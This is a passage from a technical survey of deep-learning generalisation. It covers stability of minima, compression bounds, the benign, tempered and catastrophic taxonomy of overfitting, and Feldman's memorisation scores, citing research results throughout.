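|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

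Across all three networks and two datasets, gradient descent led by 21 to 30 points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. The lead shrank in most cases, but for the deeper network on MNIST it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more as data grow. The trend is consistent with this, but gradient descent still led clearly at the largest size they tested, and ordinary training sets are a hundred times larger. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who found that, with larger training sets, the most common perfect fits often predicted as well as carefully trained networks. In one of those examples, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

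Results on network width and depth conflict more sharply. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped gradient descent but not random search, and that extra depth hurt both. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped random search. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, random search generalises worse with width and better with depth. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) also reports that the most common perfect fits generalised better in deeper networks, on a toy problem of points arranged in spirals. So there is no general answer to how much the architecture contributes to generalisation, though it clearly isn't the only factor.

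### Minima where gradient descent can stay

Another explanation is that the step size limits which minima training can settle in. Near a minimum, the loss along a given direction is approximately λu²/2, where u is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λu, so a step of size η changes u to (1 − ηλ)u. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it. A minimum is therefore *stable* only if no curvature exceeds 2/η, so larger steps require flatter minima. For example, η = 0.4 allows curvatures up to 5, while η = 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200. In many experiments, the largest curvature rises during training until it hovers around 2/η.

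Qiao and colleagues proved what stability means for the fitted function. They studied regression with a single input number and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Measure how much the function f bends by adding up the changes in its slope, with a weight g(x) that is largest in the middle of the data. Every stable solution satisfies

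∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max√(2L),

where L is the training loss and the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max. The first two terms come to 2 for η = 0.4 and 99.5 for η = 0.01. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a huge network has no more freedom to bend than a small one.

Fitting noise takes far more bending than this. Suppose the true function is zero, the n inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance of about 1/n, so the slope has to change by about σn at each of the n points, which makes the total bending of order σn². Qiao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot settle on a perfect fit unless the step size is at most of order 1/n². With 1,000 examples, that is a millionth, up to a constant factor.

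They also prove that, away from the edges of the data, the gap between training and population error vanishes as the sample size n grows. In an experiment with 30 noisy points and 100 hidden units, a step size of 0.4 gave a smooth curve that ignored most of the noise, while 0.01 gave a more jagged one. As they varied the step size, the error followed the U-shaped curve that textbooks show for model complexity.

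In this setting, networks predict well because they don't fit the training data perfectly. A theory of perfect fits may therefore explain less of ordinary training than it seems to, especially in regression. Classifiers can still fit every label, as they did in the experiments, because with the usual classification losses the curvature can fall as the outputs grow.

Stability gives much weaker protection when inputs have many dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proved that for inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the worst-case train-test gap of stable solutions cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples. At that rate, halving the gap takes at least about 45 times as much data with ten dimensions, and more than 10¹⁵ times as much with 100. For networks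 trained with a penalty on large weights, the guaranteed rate is about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so about 16 times as much data is enough.

Low curvature doesn't guarantee small weights, because curvature is averaged over the training data. In high dimensions, a hidden unit can easily respond to only a few examples, and its weights can then be large while the average curvature stays low. When Liang and colleagues trained on 512 noisy examples with ten input dimensions and a large step size, each hidden unit responded to at most about 10% of the examples. With a small step size and a weight penalty, all units stayed active.

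With five input dimensions, doubling the data cut the error by only about 7% under plain gradient descent, judging by the reported slope, compared with at least 29% under the weight penalty. The theorem shows that flatness alone isn't a sufficient explanation. It doesn't rule out that flatness helps image classifiers, because it assumes inputs spread evenly through a ball, and photographs are not spread that way.

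### Whether simplicity explains anything

Small norms, smooth curves and short descriptions all sound like kinds of simplicity, and many researchers say that training works because it favours simple fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation borrows its authority from classical theory, where simplicity is a property of a class of models and theorems link a class's low capacity to a small gap between training and test error. The newer explanations call a single model simple, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They argue that using the word "simplicity" this way makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

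They add that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. The same model can have a short description in one encoding and a long one in another, or a small norm in one set of features and a large norm in another.

Suppose the label in the regression example depends on one of the 10,000 small features instead of the large one. That feature needs a weight of 100 to have the same influence as the large one had. The smallest-norm fit recovers only about 1% of that weight, because spreading the pattern over other features adds much less to the norm. The training error is still zero and the preference for small weights is the same, but the predictions are almost useless. Small norms helped earlier because the useful feature was large.

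A theorem in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) makes this dependence explicit for linear models, under assumptions about how the data arise. Leaving out correction terms, it bounds the squared error of the smallest-norm fit by

(σ + ‖w*‖√(s/n))²,

where ‖w*‖ is the norm of the true weights and s is the total variance of the small directions. With σ = 1, the bound is 1.21 when the useful feature is the large one, compared with an actual error of about 1.02. When the useful feature is a small one, the bound is 121. So there is a link between norm and prediction, but it depends on the norm of the truth, which nobody observes. That supports the objection.

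Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues the opposite, that theory has explained all this for decades. In Wilson's view, a model needs a *soft inductive bias*, which means it can represent almost anything but is biased towards some solutions over others that fit equally well. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty γʲwⱼ² on the weight of xʲ, where γ is above 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. When the data follow a straight line, the model fits a straight line, yet a 150th-order version can also fit pure noise. Gaussian processes, which are older and much simpler models, also reproduce Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with partly wrong labels.

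These examples show convincingly that neural networks are not the only models that can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Wilson goes further and argues, partly from Chiang and colleagues' random search, that good prediction doesn't require the training algorithm's bias. Peleg and Hein's correction weakens that part of the argument.

### Guarantees from compression

Wilson's main answer to the demand for a theorem is a bound that does apply to single models. Before seeing the data, assign each model h a share P(h) of a total of 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

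population error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, the bound for a classifier fixed in advance, to each model h and allows it to fail with probability δP(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ. If a code fixed in advance can store h in C bits, then P(h) can be about 2⁻ᶜ, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. A model that compresses to a small file therefore has a small upper bound on its gap, however many weights it has.

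Ordinary files of network weights are far too big to give a useful bound. At 32 bits for each of the small Inception's weights, the square-root term for 50,000 images is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) drastically reduces the file size by letting training move the weights only within a small random subspace and then rounding them to a few values.

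On MNIST, this produced a network of 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the square-root term is about 13 points. A sharper version of the inequality gave a guaranteed error of at most 11.55% in total, where the best earlier compression bound was 46%. On ImageNet, a 46.3-kilobyte network got a guarantee of 94.1%, which is better than the 99.9% expected from guessing but says little about how good image classifiers are. For CIFAR-10, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of weights. (Such figures depend on whether P was fixed before any training, used part of the training data or started from a network trained on other images.)

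*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from a single model to one drawn at random from a distribution. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far that distribution is from P. In a flat minimum, many nearby weight settings fit about equally well, so the weights can be stored less precisely, using fewer bits. However, a flat minimum doesn't always generalise better than a sharp one.

Unlike capacity bounds, these bounds depend on whether the labels are true or random. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe on average, because it has to contain that much information about the labels. The square-root term is then about 107 percentage points, which is more than the largest possible error, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

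The volume hypothesis leads to a similar bound. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a guarantee for random search that depends on p, the probability that a random draw of weights fits all n training examples. As Pakman and colleagues explain, the search needs about 1/p draws, so it is like choosing from a list of 1/p functions. The bound on the error is therefore roughly ln(1/p)/n. For random two-class labels, p averages 2⁻ⁿ, which gives a bound of about 69%, worse than the 50% error expected from guessing.

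Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under P, which is again an assumption about the data. They are right that the bound doesn't explain why photographs allow such short classifiers. But the inequality holds for every distribution of data, and it links a property of a single model to a small gap. Classical theory has a similar limitation, since a class with low capacity is useful only if some model in it fits the data well.

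The bound supports simplicity less than it seems to, though. A short description helps because few models can have one, since there are fewer than 2^(C+1) descriptions of at most C bits. This is a counting argument, much like the classical ones. The bound would be just as valid for a code that assigned short descriptions to a few highly irregular functions. It is tighter when the fitted model belongs to a small set fixed before anyone saw the data.

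Compression also fails to explain the most surprising case, a near-optimal classifier that has fitted a lot of noise. With two classes, 50,000 examples and 15% wrong labels, any perfect fit needs at least about 30,500 bits on average to record which labels are wrong. The square-root term is then at least 46 percentage points, and even a sharper inequality for zero training error gives an error bound of about 34%. Yet the smallest-norm classifier in the earlier example had an error of almost exactly 15%. The bound increases with every bit of stored noise, whether or not that noise affects a new prediction. The regression theory distinguishes harmless noise from harmful noise, but needs much stronger assumptions about the data.

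The biases of neural networks suit some kinds of data better than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss work by Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have statistical regularities, such as power-law scaling, that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for image classification but a poor match for some other tasks, including learning from tables of data.

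## Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Minimum-norm regression can fit noisy labels at almost no cost, but that doesn't mean neural networks can. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, compared methods by what happens to their error as the training set grows without limit. Take a problem with K equally common classes. If Rₙ is a method's average population error after training on n examples, and R* is the Bayes error, overfitting can be:

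- *benign*: Rₙ tends to R*, so the excess error vanishes
- *tempered*: Rₙ tends to a value above R* but below 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing
- *catastrophic*: Rₙ tends to 1 − 1/K

In regression, catastrophic overfitting means that the squared error grows without limit. The three types describe a training method, including any rule for enlarging the network as the amount of data grows, rather than a single trained network.

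### Copying the nearest label

The nearest-neighbour rule is the standard tempered method. Suppose there are two classes, and noise flips each label with probability p, in the training and test data alike. With enough data, the closest training example is so similar to a new input that both have the same true class. The copied label then disagrees with the new one only if noise flipped exactly one of them, which happens with probability

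p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

At p = 20%, the error tends to 32%. The Bayes error is 20%, so the excess error settles at 12 percentage points, and more data won't reduce it.

Experimental papers often report *clean error* instead, which is the error against the true labels before any flips. For the nearest-neighbour rule it tends to p, or 20% here. A clean error of c corresponds to an excess error of (1 − 2p)c, which again gives 12 points.

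A vote among the three nearest neighbours is wrong only if noise flipped at least two of their labels. This cuts the clean error to 10.4% and the excess error to 6.2 points. With five neighbours, the excess error is 3.5 points. The excess error reaches zero only if the number of neighbours keeps growing with the data. But voting no longer fits the training data perfectly, because a training example's neighbours can outvote its own label.

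### Kernel regression

Kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples, can show all three types. Any similarity function is a sum of patterns with strengths λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, its eigenvalues, which play the same role as the variances in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem. For a perfect fit to labels with noise variance σ², Mallinar and colleagues used this approximation for the test error:

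error ≈ n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × (σ² + the part of the signal not yet learned), where Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

The constant κ is set so that the Lᵢ add up to n. Each Lᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the method has learned pattern i. If nearly every Lᵢ is close to 0 or 1, their squares also add up to almost n, and the first factor becomes very large. If the total is spread over many patterns, each with a small Lᵢ, the squares add up to much less than n and the factor stays near 1.

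As n grows, the unlearned signal vanishes and only the noise matters. The limit depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall:

| Eigenvalues fall as | Test error tends to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i lnᵅi), with α > 1 | σ² | Benign |
| 1/iᵅ, with α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| 1/i^(ln i) or faster | infinity | Catastrophic |

The condition in the first row is the same narrow one that Bartlett and colleagues found for linear regression. Mallinar and colleagues know of no common kernel that meets it when the inputs have a fixed dimension. Adding a penalty on large weights also makes the error tend to σ², but then the fit is no longer perfect. The formula comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics, though it closely matches experiments.

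For the Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with distance, α = (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data. Fitting the noise therefore adds σ²/d to the error, which is 100% of the noise variance in one dimension, 10% in ten and 1% in a hundred. The Gaussian kernel is smoother, its eigenvalues fall much faster, and it overfits catastrophically. Infinitely wide ReLU networks can behave like the Laplace kernel, so the theory predicts tempered overfitting for them. With other activation functions, such networks can overfit catastrophically.

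### Deep networks and early stopping

Mallinar and colleagues trained a large residual network, a Wide ResNet, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They used 5,000 to 40,000 images and flipped up to half of the training labels. Clean error rose with the flip rate, and the rise persisted as the training set grew, which suggests tempered overfitting. They found the same pattern on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with up to 90% wrong labels, and on two digit-recognition tasks.

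It also appeared in a much simpler task, where the inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the true label was always +1. Even with hundreds of thousands of examples and few flipped labels, a three-layer network that fitted every label did not predict +1 everywhere.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* reports that in classification, the plots of clean error against label flip rate all seem to approach lines of slope one. If so, flipping 20% of the labels would give a clean error of about 20%, no better than copying the label of the nearest training example. The paper leaves the reason as an open question.

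Early stopping changed the result. When training was stopped at the best moment, Wide ResNets classifying zeros and ones from photographs of house numbers approached zero clean error as data grew, even with many flipped labels. A smaller network trained for one epoch on handwritten digits did the same. In a regression task with a constant target plus noise, test error was near its minimum early in training. It began to rise once training error fell below the noise variance, by which point the network must have started to fit the noise.

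In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found a different pattern in large networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 1,400 pictures of automobiles with random labels. In small or shallow networks, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the networks fitted the automobiles' labels. Large, deep networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and it barely rose afterwards. The result was similar when the randomly labelled images were of cats and dogs.

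This conflicts with the Wide ResNet results, where early stopping clearly helped. Training time may be one reason. Mallinar and colleagues trained those networks for 60 epochs, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained theirs for up to 1,500, and test error in large networks can fall again late in training. Telling cats from dogs with so few images is also difficult, so a shortage of data could hide damage that is obvious on easy digits. Finally, a network can perform best at the end of training without its overfitting being benign, because its excess error may not vanish as the amount of data grows.

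Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also proved that fitting the training data perfectly can give lower test error than stopping at any earlier point, for a kernel model in which some labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. The kernel has a linear part that learns the rule and a higher-order part that lets the model fit the random labels. On new inputs, the higher-order part acts like a penalty on large weights. If this penalty is too weak, stopping early gives lower test error. If it is too strong, test error falls until the end of training, but a different kernel would do better. At the boundary between these cases, the perfect fit has the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any time in training. The analysis doesn't explain how a deep network would reach such a balance.

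### The role of dimension

In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) mathematically analysed the task in which the true label is constant. Their networks have one hidden layer and fit every training label, and the theorems assume that training has found roughly the smallest weights that do so.

With one input dimension, overfitting is tempered. When a point wrongly labelled −1 lies between two points correctly labelled +1, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at the mislabelled point to +1 at each neighbour, crossing zero halfway. The network therefore misclassifies about half of the space between the mislabelled point and its neighbours. Adding data shrinks these regions but creates proportionally more of them, so the clean error stays proportional to p.

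Overfitting is benign for small p when the input dimension is at least about the square of the number of examples. The inputs are then nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can fit each wrong label with weights that hardly affect other inputs. Its constant terms, or *biases*, supply the correct answer everywhere else. Without biases, a network with two hidden units that fits even one wrong label has a clean error of at least 50%.

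In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, clean error fell gradually from the tempered line towards zero as the dimension grew. Increasing the number of hidden units from 50 to 3,000 made little difference. When nearly half of the labels were wrong, clean error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension tested.

Ordinary image data falls far short of the dimension condition. Ignoring constants, a dataset of 50,000 images would need about 2.5 billion input numbers per image, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) only requires the dimension to be proportional to the number of examples, and proves cases of both benign and harmful overfitting. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet even this weaker condition unless the constant is small.

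With a fixed dimension, a preference for smooth functions isn't enough to make overfitting benign. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved this for functions that fit noisy regression data perfectly and are nearly as smooth as possible. They measured smoothness by a *Sobolev norm*, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order k. The proof has three steps:

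1. Place a smooth bump at each training point, with the height of its label and a width limited by the distance to the next point. The sum of the bumps fits the data perfectly, so the smoothest perfect fit cannot have a much larger norm.
2. Many training points have noisy labels and are not too close to other points.
3. A function with such a small norm cannot return quickly from a noisy label to the true value. It is wrong throughout a region around each of these points. Each region has a volume of order 1/n, but their number grows in proportion to n, so the total error does not vanish.

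The theorem covers only values of k between d/q and 1.5d/q, where q is the power to which the norm raises the derivatives. It also weakens quickly for rougher functions. With q = 2 and k in the middle of its range, allowing twice the smallest possible norm reduces the guaranteed excess error by a factor of 256. The theorem therefore does not rule out fits with very narrow spikes. Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues showing that kernel regression can overfit benignly in a fixed dimension with a suitable kernel width.

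Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, avoided assumptions about smoothness by choosing a deep ReLU network at random from all those that fit the training data. If a much smaller network can represent the truth and a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the chosen network's error is at most about Wε, where W is its width. This resembles tempered overfitting, but the bound is weak for wide networks. Even ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width 1,000 gets a useful bound only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. The bound also doesn't rule out benign overfitting, because the actual error could be much lower.

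### What a model stores and what it expresses

Benign and tempered interpolators both reproduce the noise in their training labels, but they differ in how much of it affects their predictions on other inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, measured the reproduced noise and its effect on those predictions separately, in bits.

*Storage* is the information that a trained model W contains about its n training labels, beyond what the training inputs already reveal:

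I(W; Yⁿ | Xⁿ) = H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ) − H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ, W).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For every interpolator, the last term is zero because running the model on the training inputs recovers every label, so storage equals nH(Y | X), the total label noise.

*Expression* concerns a new input x. Imagine retraining the model many times on fresh samples and recording its prediction at x each time. The *expressed information* V(x) is the entropy of these predictions. With two classes, if a share π of the retrained models gives the less common answer, then

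V(x) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π).

V is 0 if all the models agree and 1 bit if they split evenly. Models can agree on the wrong answer. Nikolaou calls it *modal bias* when the most frequent prediction at x differs from the Bayes optimal one.

For two classes, these quantities determine the excess error exactly. Let η(x) be the probability that the label at x is the first class. The excess error is the average over inputs of

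- |2η(x) − 1| × π(x), where the most frequent prediction is the Bayes optimal one
- |2η(x) − 1| × (1 − π(x)), where it is not

For the nearest-neighbour rule with 20% flipped labels, the most frequent prediction is right and π tends to 20%. The formula gives 0.6 × 20% = 12 points, as before. With more than two classes, V and modal bias give upper and lower bounds instead of an exact value.

Nikolaou compared five methods on an artificial task. Each input has an informative number Z from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant bits. The true label depends on whether Z is at least 4, and noise flips it 20% of the time when Z is even and 10% when Z is odd. The Bayes error is 15%. The noise amounts to 0.595 bits per example, so a model that interpolates 4,096 examples stores about 2,437 bits of noise.

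| Method | Prediction at a new input | V (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | Majority label among training examples with the same Z | 0.007 | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | Average of many decision trees | 0.045 | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | Sum of trees that correct one another's errors | 0.406 | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | Label of the closest training example | 0.642 | 12.5 points |
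| Full-depth decision tree | Label of the leaf the input falls into | 0.660 | 13.1 points |

All five had a training error of 0.1% rather than zero because a few training inputs appeared twice with conflicting labels, which no classifier can fit.

Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth method to show that a model can memorise all its training data, including the noise, while the noise has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. The method stores every training input with its label. If an input matches a stored one, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. Otherwise it takes a vote among roughly 500 training examples with the same Z, so a few wrong labels cannot change the result. Fewer than 1% of new inputs match a stored one, so the stored noise rarely affects their predictions. A random forest similarly reduces the effect of noise by averaging its trees, while a single full-depth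 tree reproduces much of the noise in its predictions.

Training error cannot separate these methods, and bounds based on the information in the weights are not much help either. A standard bound on the train-test gap for classification is √(I(W;S)/(2n)), where I(W;S) is the information, in nats, that the weights contain about the training sample S. Because an interpolator stores all the label noise, the bound here is at least 45 percentage points for every method and any amount of data. The actual gaps ranged from about 15 to 28 points.

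Nikolaou concludes that such bounds cannot distinguish benign from tempered interpolators. The theorem establishes the slightly weaker claim that the bound stays large even for benign interpolators. The bound's exact value may still vary between methods, because I(W;S) also includes information about the inputs.

Nikolaou then uses these terms to redefine the taxonomy. Overfitting is benign if V and modal bias both vanish, tempered if only modal bias vanishes, and catastrophic if modal bias remains. The definition of benign matches Mallinar and colleagues', and Bartlett and colleagues give conditions under which the expressed label noise vanishes in minimum-norm regression. The other two definitions don't fully match. A method that is consistently wrong on 2% of inputs has lasting modal bias, so it is catastrophic by Nikolaou's definition, but Mallinar and colleagues would call it tempered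 because its error may be far below that of guessing. If a method's predictions approach a coin toss while the right answer remains slightly more common, Mallinar and colleagues would call it catastrophic, but it is tempered by Nikolaou's definition.

V also depends on more than label noise. With few training examples, predictions can change from one training set to another even if every label is correct. Nikolaou suggests holding the training inputs fixed to isolate the effect of the labels, but has not yet tested this on deep networks.

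### Finite data and clean labels

All three types are defined by the error a network would approach as its training set grew without limit, which no experiment can measure directly. Nikolaou also trained a network with 512 hidden units to fit the artificial task, and its excess error rose from 5.1 to 7.5 points as the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples. Nikolaou calls this tempered, but the figures don't show where the error would settle.

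The type of overfitting can also depend on what else grows with the dataset. Memorise-and-smooth is benign only if the number of irrelevant bits grows fast enough to keep training inputs distinct. With 16 bits, a much larger sample would contain many repeated inputs with conflicting labels, and no classifier could fit them all. In practice, a tempered method whose fitted noise adds 1% to the error may beat a benign one that needs an enormous dataset to approach the optimum.

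The taxonomy is also designed for noisy labels. In the kernel formula, the error from unlearned signal disappears as the amount of data grows, but with a finite training set it can be the main problem. Ranade and Sahai give an example without label noise, using many-example versions of their regression problem with γ = 100 and d = 50,000. Fitting 500 training examples exactly leaves a test error of 0.25, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The best linear predictor built from the training examples reaches the same test error with only about 15 of them, but it has to fit their labels inexactly.

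A method can count as tempered without fitting any noise. If a model is too rigid to represent the true pattern, its error also settles above the Bayes error, and Mallinar and colleagues explicitly include such underfitting in the tempered class.

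## Memorisation of single examples

Error rates describe a network's average performance. They don't show which training labels the network could have worked out from the other examples and which it had to memorise. One way to find out is to leave an example out, train again and see whether the network still predicts its label. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used this idea to define a memorisation score for each training example i:

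mem(i) = P(the network predicts label i after training on all the data) − P(it predicts label i after training on all the data except example i)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". If networks trained with the photograph call it a dog 100% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 5% of the time, the score is 0.95. An ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat might score 0.01, because networks trained without it classify it correctly 99% of the time. Feldman counts a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

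The networks fit both labels, so a network can fit a label without memorising it. It can also memorise some labels while getting others wrong. Inception V3 missed some of the random ImageNet labels, but it must have memorised almost all of the ones it got right.

On average, the score equals the expected train-test gap, apart from the negligible effect of training on one fewer example. Averaged over the training set, the first probability is 1 minus the training error. The second concerns an example the network has not seen, so on average it is 1 minus the population error after training on n − 1 examples. (Feldman's printed lemma has the two errors the wrong way round.) A gap of 16 points means an average score of about 0.16, but 16% of the labels might score 1 and the rest 0, or every label might score 0.16. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, their review of memorisation research,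 therefore object to using the gap to measure memorisation.

Memorising a label also takes much less information than memorising the input. A network can memorise that a photograph's label is "dog" without storing enough to reproduce the photograph, whereas some language models reproduce whole passages of their training text. Memorising inputs may sometimes be unavoidable. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate method must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details.

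### The long-tail argument

Theories of benign overfitting explain how fitting odd or wrong labels can be harmless. Feldman argues that it can be necessary for the best accuracy:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed close up, in flight or among leaves. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a pattern called a *long tail*.
2. A training set of n examples therefore contains many subpopulations exactly once.
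3. The other examples often don't reveal the label of such a one-off example, so a network can fit it only by memorising it.
4. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising its one example can reduce the population error by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, or the label is wrong, the network gains almost nothing.
5. A single example doesn't show which of these cases applies, so a learner has to memorise the useless labels in order to get the useful ones.

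In one of Feldman's examples, there are two equally likely labels. Half of the data comes from 5,000 moderately rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half comes from 50 million extremely rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 1,840 of the moderately rare subpopulations exactly once, and about 5,000 of the extremely rare ones exactly once. Guessing the labels of those 5,000 adds almost nothing to the error, but guessing the labels of the 1,840 adds 1,840 × 1/10,000 × ½, or about 9 percentage points. Since the learner can't tell which single examples come from the moderately rare subpopulations, it has to memorise all 6,840 labels to avoid this error.

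In general, for data without label noise, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. The lowest achievable error is that of the best method given the same amount of training data. It can be well above the Bayes error, because no method knows the labels of subpopulations it has never seen.

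Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, guessing the labels of these examples raises the error by about 0.47 × 17% × 90%, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

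Label noise reduces the extra error that comes from not memorising. Feldman multiplies that error by the margin by which the given label is more likely to be right than any other. Memorising a one-off label is therefore still best if most such labels are correct. But if a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. So the argument doesn't justify memorising the label "dog" for a cat unless the cat is very unusual.

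### How well the premises hold

The argument holds only if enough subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, which a long tail alone doesn't guarantee. Feldman proves that if no subpopulations are in this range, ignoring the one-off examples barely increases the error on new data, however many there are. Human annotations of one object-detection dataset, SUN, show long tails both in the classes and in how visible the objects' parts are. For most datasets, nobody has a list of the relevant subpopulations, which also depend on the features the network has learned.

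Memorising one example must also improve predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman proves that it does for nearest-neighbour classifiers when the subpopulations form tight clusters, and for large-margin linear classifiers in high dimensions under similar conditions. For deep networks, this is a plausible assumption.

The weakest premise is that a learner can't distinguish useful rare examples from errors. It holds in Feldman's model because the subpopulations have no other distinguishing features, but real examples do have them. *APEX* (2026) cites work by D'souza and colleagues in which rare but valid examples and noisy ones behaved differently during training. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that current theories treat unusual examples and errors alike. A learner that could separate them, even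 partly, could ignore some of the errors without generalising worse. It would still have to memorise the useful rare examples, so this objection weakens only the claim that memorising errors is necessary.

Differentially private training, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the model, provides some indirect evidence. Feldman cites private models that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. Private models have very small train-test gaps, and in another study that Feldman cites, the images that only the private models misclassified were outliers or atypical. But private training also adds random noise, which can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

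### Scores for real images

Computing the scores directly is impractical. With 50,000 examples, leaving out each one in turn and retraining about 100 times to reduce the random error to about 0.1 would take five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it, so each run contributed to every score.

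The memorisation scores come from 2,000 networks trained on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, enough to keep the typical random error of a score below about 0.05. The scores describe training on 70% of the data, where labels are somewhat harder to predict from the other training examples than they would be with the full dataset.

About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Retraining without the 32% reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of random examples were removed. Memorised examples were therefore more useful than average, but the difference is small given that about 400,000 photographs were removed. The comparison doesn't separate useful rare images from mislabelled ones.

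*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found the same result in text classification. But *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet examples by self-influence, an approximation to the memorisation score, and found that removing the lowest-ranked examples hurt accuracy more than removing the highest-ranked. Both results can be true, because random removal takes some examples of every common pattern, while removing only the easiest examples may eliminate some patterns entirely. Usynin and colleagues also warn that such approximations often agree poorly with actual retraining in deep networks.

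Feldman and Zhang's stronger evidence comes from pairs of training and test images. They defined the *influence* of a training example on a test example as the change in accuracy on the test example when the training example is included in the training set. They then looked for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

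| Dataset | Pairs | Test examples affected | Affected by only one training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

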